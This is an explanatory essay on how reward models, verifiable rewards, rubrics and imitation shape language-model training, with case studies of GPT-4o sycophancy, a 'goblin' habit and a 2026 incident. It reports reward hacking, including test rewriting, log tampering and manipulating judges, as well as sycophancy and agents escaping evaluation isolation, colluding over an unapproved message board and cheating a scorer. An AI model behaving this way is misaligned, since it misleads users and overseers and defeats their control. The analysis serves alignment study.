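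This predicts that a reward model won't help when judging is as complicated as writing. The researchers tested two such cases. When summaries were only two words long, online training raised the win rate by about one point at most. When they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, online training brought no improvement. Computing that score requires the human summary, and a model that had the summary could copy it.

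Both results fit the theory, but they also have other possible explanations. A two-word summary leaves little room for improvement, and a reward model that isn't given the human summary may predict ROUGE-L too poorly for training on its scores to help. In a more direct test, reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. All of this evidence comes from one task, with fairly small models and mostly a language model as the judge.

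Other comparisons are mixed. Swamy and colleagues cite five, from universities and companies, in which online methods beat offline ones. The original DPO results do not show this advantage, and neither does the experiment by Malik and colleagues, in which PPO with a decent reward model only roughly matched DPO. PPO did worse when the reward model came from a different starting model, a risk that DPO avoids.

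These comparisons often change several things at once. PPO differs from DPO in its algorithm, its use of fresh answers and its separate reward model, so when PPO does better, it is unclear which difference is responsible. The experiments by Swamy and colleagues separate the effect of the reward model and fresh answers from that of the algorithm, and they are the best evidence that the extra step can be worthwhile. Their better version also used DPO's loss, so the result isn't evidence for PPO's algorithm.

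A separate reward model is also easier to audit before it affects a policy. With DPO, developers can calculate the implicit reward of any answer, but only from a policy they have already started to train. The accuracy of that implicit reward is also a poor guide to how good the policy is.

### Replacing preferences with automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, for example by comparing it with the known result of a maths problem or by running tests on a piece of code. Developers can then give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and train the policy with GRPO or a similar algorithm. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If two out of eight attempts at a problem pass, GRPO gives those two an advantage of 1.73 each and the other six −0.58, so training makes the successful attempts more likely.

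RLVR removes the judges and the reward model but keeps policy learning. This avoids disagreements over taste, wrong answers that persuade judges, and a reward model's unreliable scores on unfamiliar text. If the explanation proposed by Swamy and colleagues is right, RLVR should work especially well, because running a program's tests is usually far simpler than writing the program.

In Olmo 3.1 Instruct, reinforcement learning on mostly checkable tasks raised the competition mathematics score by more than twice as many points as preference training had. The two stages used different data, though, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods.

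Developers now use automatic checks for much of the training that teaches models to reason and write code. Mellum2's reinforcement learning used only such checks, and the coding tasks in Anthropic's study of reward hacking came from its production training, so at least one leading developer relies on tests. Swamy and colleagues point to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as reasoning models whose developers used reinforcement learning on the models' own answers. But few leading companies publish the proportions of their training data, and the open recipes generally still use preferences or model judges for conversation.

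The reward is still a proxy, though. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check on the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess with an invented explanation. If the policy can't solve a multiple-choice question with four options, about a quarter of its guesses will still be right, and training will reinforce the invented reasoning in those attempts along with the answer. Training should still favour sound reasoning on questions where it succeeds more often than guessing, so the problem is worst on questions beyond the policy's ability.

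Tests have a similar weakness. Suppose a function has to sort any list of numbers but the developers test it on only three lists. A program that stores the three correct outputs passes without sorting anything. An agent that can edit files may find it easier to rewrite the tests. Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests and exploiting logs among the ways agents bypass a task altogether. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that learning such tricks sometimes affects behaviour well beyond coding.

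Checks can also reject good answers. A program that compares text exactly will mark "0.5" wrong if the stored answer is "1/2". These errors are easier to repair than those in a neural reward model, because a developer can read the code, correct it and run it again on old answers. Hiding some tests from the policy and preventing it from editing the rest should also help.

Even a perfect check does not solve the problems of policy learning. The CoinRun agent had a correct, automatic reward and still learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

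### Rubrics scored by a model

Most requests don't have an answer that a program can check. A rubric breaks the judgement into written criteria, and a language model decides which ones an answer meets. The reward is then a weighted average:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. A rubric for the panicking presenter might give one point for acknowledging the stress, three for a practical suggestion and one for not promising that the talk will go well. The warm answer would meet all three criteria and score 1. The blunt answer gives practical advice, but it doesn't acknowledge the stress and it tells the user that they will be fine, so it would get three of the five points and score 0.6.

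With a rubric, developers can write criteria for a particular prompt and see which ones an answer failed. The judge's scores can be used directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, whereas Constitutional AI used written principles to label comparisons and then fitted a preference model to them. Developers also have to choose the rubric's weights, which makes the trade-offs between criteria visible but leaves open who should decide them.

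Several recent recipes use a similar method. *RLBFF* bases the reward on a judge's yes-or-no verdict about whether a response satisfies a principle. The Olmo 3 team kept its reasoning models' chat scores from falling by mixing in chat prompts graded by a language model. This is modest evidence that model grading can preserve conversational quality, but the experiment didn't compare detailed rubrics with a learned reward model, so it doesn't show that rubrics are better.

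Rubrics bring back two familiar errors. The first is that a rubric can omit a criterion that matters. The presenter's rubric has none for length, so an answer with a sympathetic opening and 20 suggestions also scores 1, even though a panicking person may not want to read it. Adding a criterion would fix this case, but developers have to notice the omission first.

The other error comes from the judge. Wang and colleagues note that when an AI judge supplies the reward, the policy learns to satisfy that model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots and its bias toward certain kinds of language. They list rubric grading among the settings where policies may hide mistakes or manipulate the judge. For example, if an answer says "I have checked this against the official guidance", a judge without access to the guidance might mark an accuracy criterion as met.

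The judge may have learned from human preferences, through post-training or through training as a reward model. In that case, a rubric moves preference modelling into the judge rather than removing it, and gives the judge more specific questions to answer.

Wang and colleagues argue that reward models, tests and AI judges share a basic flaw. Each compresses many aspects of an answer into a simple score, so good and bad answers can get the same reward, and training leads the policy to the bad ones when they are easier to produce. They call this the proxy compression hypothesis. It is useful for finding errors but rather weak as a prediction, because every practical score leaves something out. The risk depends on how easily the policy can reach a bad answer that scores well. A check on a maths result is much harder to fool than a grade for kindness, although both compress the answer.

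### Training on demonstrations alone

Developers could also skip preferences and rewards and train the policy to imitate good answers. This is supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of the InstructGPT recipe. It is simple and stable, and the policy has no reward to exploit.

Liu, Shi and Sun give three reasons why training a model to copy demonstrations isn't enough. Good demonstrations are expensive to write in large numbers. A fixed set doesn't adapt when users' preferences change. And for qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity, there is often no single correct answer to copy.

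Imitation also reproduces the faults of its examples. Rafailov and colleagues describe a misconception that half of people believe. Developers want a language model to be able to describe the misconception, but not to present it as true in half of its answers on the subject. Comparisons can mark the mistaken examples as worse, which pure imitation cannot do. This is also why a model trained only by imitation struggles to outperform the people it copies, as the 2020 work on Reddit summaries found.

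One method, SPIN, tries to avoid collecting human comparisons by treating each human demonstration as preferred to the model's own answer. Swamy and colleagues prove that, for a simple version of SPIN with a linear loss, the average update is the same as in ordinary imitation. Pairing demonstrations with the model's own answers in this way adds no information about which of those answers people would have liked.

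## How far does the division into two steps explain alignment failures?

Although DPO has no separate reward model and automatic checks need no human judges, researchers still explain most failures of both in two ways. Either training rewarded the wrong thing, or the policy learned something other than what training rewarded. Ji and colleagues call the two steps "fundamental contexts" for alignment, and other researchers have grouped the challenges of alignment similarly.

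### Why start from these two steps?

Imitation and reinforcement learning had produced very capable systems, but developers still had to work out how to define a reward for behaviour as complicated as a conversation, and how to express human values so that a powerful system stays controllable and ethical. Combining preference modelling with policy learning had brought progress, most visibly in chatbots. Mainly because of this success, Ji and colleagues base much of the rest of their survey's discussion on these two steps. They add that many alignment failures appear during policy learning.

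This is a good reason to study the two steps first, but some failures may arise outside them. The survey's framework has four parts, and both steps fall within the first, learning from feedback. The other parts cover inputs unlike the training data, testing, and governance. Developers use what they learn from testing and governance to revise their requirements for the next round of training.

Ji and colleagues describe learning from feedback in terms of a system, feedback and a proxy. The system is what developers want to align, such as a chatbot or a robot. Feedback is information the system gets from people, AI systems, or people assisted by AI. The proxy is a model of that feedback, such as a reward model. Feedback can reach the system directly, as in imitation, or through the proxy, as in RLHF.

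Separating feedback from the proxy helps distinguish two causes of a bad reward model. The model may predict the judges badly, or it may predict them well when the judges are wrong. More training data can fix only the first problem.

The survey also cites a more general reason for the division, which is that labels, scores, demonstrations and comparisons can all be seen as attempts to convey a hidden reward function. If so, every method has to infer the reward and act on it, even one like DPO that does both at once. This argument assumes that people have a reward function to convey, an assumption that Casper and colleagues count among the problems of RLHF.

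### Three ways to sort the problems

Leike and colleagues list five challenges for reward modelling:

1. People may not be able to give enough feedback.
2. The feedback may not cover the situations the agent will meet.
3. The agent may hack the reward.
4. Some outcomes are too costly to happen even once, so the agent has to learn about them without trying them.
5. The agent may not learn what the reward model rewards (the reward-result gap).

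They then match these challenges with ten approaches. Collecting feedback throughout training, for example, should help with the first three challenges. Only adversarial training, uncertainty estimates, and building in better assumptions about the task address the reward-result gap, and each of these also addresses at least two other challenges. So a problem that arises in one step may not have a remedy specific to that step.

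Casper and colleagues give a longer list of 23 problems in four groups, and mark each as tractable (fixable within RLHF) or fundamental. They class ten as fundamental: four of the ten feedback problems, four of the five reward-model problems, and two of the six policy problems. They class both problems that come from training the reward model and policy together as tractable.

These counts depend on how finely the researchers divided the problems, so they don't show that reward models cause most of the trouble. Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems "soft". For example, they class careless mistakes by judges as tractable, although nobody can eliminate them. A problem they call fundamental isn't necessarily caused by RLHF. A system trained by another method can also misbehave in unfamiliar situations, and the researchers acknowledge that many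 of the challenges they list are not unique to RLHF.

| Problem | Ji and colleagues | Leike and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges can't evaluate the work | Learning from feedback | Not among the five challenges, but recursive reward modelling is meant to solve it | Feedback, fundamental |
| People want different things | Limitation of reward modelling | Outside the paper's scope | Reward model, fundamental |
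| The policy exploits a faulty reward | Learning from feedback | Reward hacking | Reward model, fundamental |
| The reward is right but the policy learns the wrong goal | Learning under distribution shift | Reward-result gap | Policy, fundamental |
| The policy changes the data that it or the reward model later learns from | Learning under distribution shift | Not listed | Joint training, tractable |

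The clearest disagreement is about reward hacking. Leike and colleagues say that better reward models could in principle stop an agent from exploiting errors in the reward, while Casper and colleagues class the problem as fundamental. The two positions differ less in practice, because Leike and colleagues also say that reward hacking may be the greatest practical weakness of reward modelling, and Casper and colleagues are concerned with the imperfect reward models that developers can build.

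Leike and colleagues see collecting feedback while the policy trains as a remedy for reward hacking, but Casper and colleagues warn that it can also entrench errors. If the reward model overrates a feature, the policy produces more of it, and answers without that feature gradually disappear from the pairs that judges see. Judges then can't correct the mistake by choosing those answers. Both effects are plausible, and which one is stronger probably depends on whether the judges notice the error while the policy's answers still vary.

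Even within a single list, some problems fit more than one group. Casper and colleagues discuss sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, under both feedback and policy. They put biases from pretraining under policy, but their example also involves the reward model. If the pretrained model's confident answers tend to be correct, the reward model learns to favour confidence, and the policy then becomes more confident.

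### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough detail to trace the failure from users' judgements to the model's behaviour.

The failure began with users' ratings. Users could give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings were an imperfect guide to which answers helped them.

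OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, among other things. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen without either signal changing. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight in the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.60. The thumbs signal could predict users' ratings perfectly and still do harm if it is given too much weight.

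The policy then learned to give more agreeable answers, which scored higher under the combined reward. During use, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

The model's results on OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update anyway. It later described the release as the wrong decision.

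The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. These measure much the same approval that the new signal rewarded. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that training and evaluation tend to fail together when both depend on human approval.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

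The two-step division correctly directs attention to the reward, but it doesn't explain why a model that had worried some testers reached the public. Most of the changes OpenAI promised in this account concern testing and launch decisions. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a change to the first step.

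OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The thumbs signal is a likely cause, but the update combined it with several other changes that had each looked beneficial. The account includes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the signal's share of the effect is unknown.

### Why did the models talk about goblins?

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gave a better-tested diagnosis of a much less serious problem. The company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out.

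The first strong clue came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as in other responses. Its instructions asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference.

To check the reward, OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That is good evidence of a reward error, because the higher scores can't be explained by some tasks inviting more talk of creatures.

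The reward alone doesn't explain why the policy also mentioned goblins when nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only to training examples with that personality, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in examples without it. The policy had generalised the habit beyond the cases where training rewarded it.

The habit then entered the training data. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many references to goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

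OpenAI had to fix each part of the problem separately, by removing the faulty reward signal and filtering creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit. In this case, the division into two steps helped find the original error, but tracing it to a later model required looking at how one model's answers became another's training data.

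### The Hugging Face incident

A more serious case is harder to assign to either step. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

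Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they judged that the agents' main goal was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the agents quickly found a general way to cheat and then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheats.

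This looks like reward hacking, but the agents were in an evaluation, and a score in an evaluation doesn't normally train the model. Something must have made them care about the scorer beforehand. The two steps suggest different explanations:

- Earlier training may have rewarded cheating. In that case the reward was wrong, and the agents brought a habit that had paid off before.
- Earlier rewards may have been correct, but solving the task and satisfying the scorer always went together. The agents could then have learned to pursue the scorer, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right.

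Some evidence supports the first explanation. OpenAI's investigators found that the models became more likely to probe their environment for weaknesses over the course of training, which suggests that training was reinforcing this behaviour. OpenAI's technical report also describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations. But both explanations could be partly true, and telling them apart would require checking which attempts earned rewards.

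The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its root causes.

Preference modelling may not have been involved. Before the reports came out, Willison (2026) suspected that a training run with automatically verified rewards was the cause. If he is right, the first step has to include any way of setting the reward, such as a program that checks the result. This broader meaning is sensible, but it makes the division less informative about human preferences.

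Leike and colleagues also distinguish exploiting a mistake in the reward from tampering with the process that computes it. A more accurate reward model can fix the mistake, but preventing tampering may require more secure software and hardware, because an agent that can change its recorded score doesn't need to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, so accurate scoring alone would not have been enough.

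Leike and colleagues listed escaping containment among the problems that a correct reward function should remove. In principle, a reward that penalised every escape would give an agent no reason to try. But developers need containment most when they get the reward wrong, so containment can't depend on the reward being right.

Much of the incident falls outside both steps. Weak isolation let the agents reach other systems, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. The division also describes one policy learning from one reward, but Greenblatt counts about 1,200 agents using a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Even a full account of how training shaped each agent might not explain how they behaved as a group.

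### Can we tell which step failed?

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking can be hard to distinguish from goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a chatbot trained to be helpful, honest and harmless sometimes gives detailed harmful answers. If those answers would have received a low reward, the failure seems to be goal misgeneralisation. But if labellers had been encouraged to reward detail, the same answers might have scored highly, which would make this reward hacking.

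Developers can often run the reward model on the harmful answers to check whether it caused the behaviour. The result is harder to interpret when the situation is unlike anything in the training data. The reward model will still produce a score, but nobody chose it and it played no part in training the policy. A high score would show that the reward model is wrong about the new situation, but not that this error caused the behaviour.

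Researchers also use the terms differently. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms for reward hacking and concepts closely related to it. Two parts of their proxy compression hypothesis, the simplified score and the training that exploits it, roughly match the two steps.

The hypothesis also includes co-adaptation, in which the policy and its evaluator change in response to each other and end up with the same blind spots. The division into two steps leaves out co-adaptation, which belongs to neither step alone. It resembles the joint-training problems that Casper and colleagues list separately. They class those problems as tractable, whereas Wang and colleagues treat co-adaptation as one of the main causes of reward hacking.

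Some failures may not be attributable to a single step, even when we know exactly what happened. In Gans's example, the reward model gives its highest score to a rare bad answer, and strong optimisation, at β = 0.002, leaves the policy with an average true reward of 0.40. Replacing the reward model with a perfect one would raise this to 0.90, while keeping the faulty reward model but weakening the optimisation to β = 0.03 would raise it to 0.86.

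So correcting the first step would recover 0.50 and changing the second would recover 0.46, which together is nearly twice the amount lost. The failure required both a faulty reward and strong optimisation, so there is no clear way to say how much of it each one caused.

A related objection has been raised against the older division between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the system's behaviour reflects that objective. Ji and colleagues report complaints that people understand these terms differently, and that the division creates problems that don't need to be solved to succeed. The second complaint also applies to the division into modelling preferences and training a policy. A policy that perfectly pursued a perfect reward would behave well, but Gans's example shows that one pursuing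 a flawed reward with restraint can too.

The two steps also leave out failures that arise in pretraining or deployment. A policy can inherit a bias from internet text before anyone collects preference data, and a well-trained policy can fail because an attacker finds a prompt that gets around its training. Ji and colleagues also place malicious use and competitive pressure between companies at the boundary of alignment. For example, a chatbot that helps a criminal may be doing what its user wants.

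### Knowing where to intervene

The best argument for the division is that it helps developers decide what to change, even when it can't establish which step caused the failure. In Gans's example, either a better reward model or weaker optimisation would fix the problem. Improving the reward model may require many new judgements, while weakening the optimisation is easy but gives up a little of the possible gain. The goblin investigation is a practical example, because it identified a reward signal to remove.

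This works best if developers also check what happened before and after the two steps. They can test whether the original model already had the habit, and whether the habit disappears when they turn off memory or change the standing instructions. In the GPT-4o case, these checks could have separated the effect of memory from the effect of the new reward. The checks would not have prevented the launch, because OpenAI had already heard its testers' doubts and decided to go ahead.
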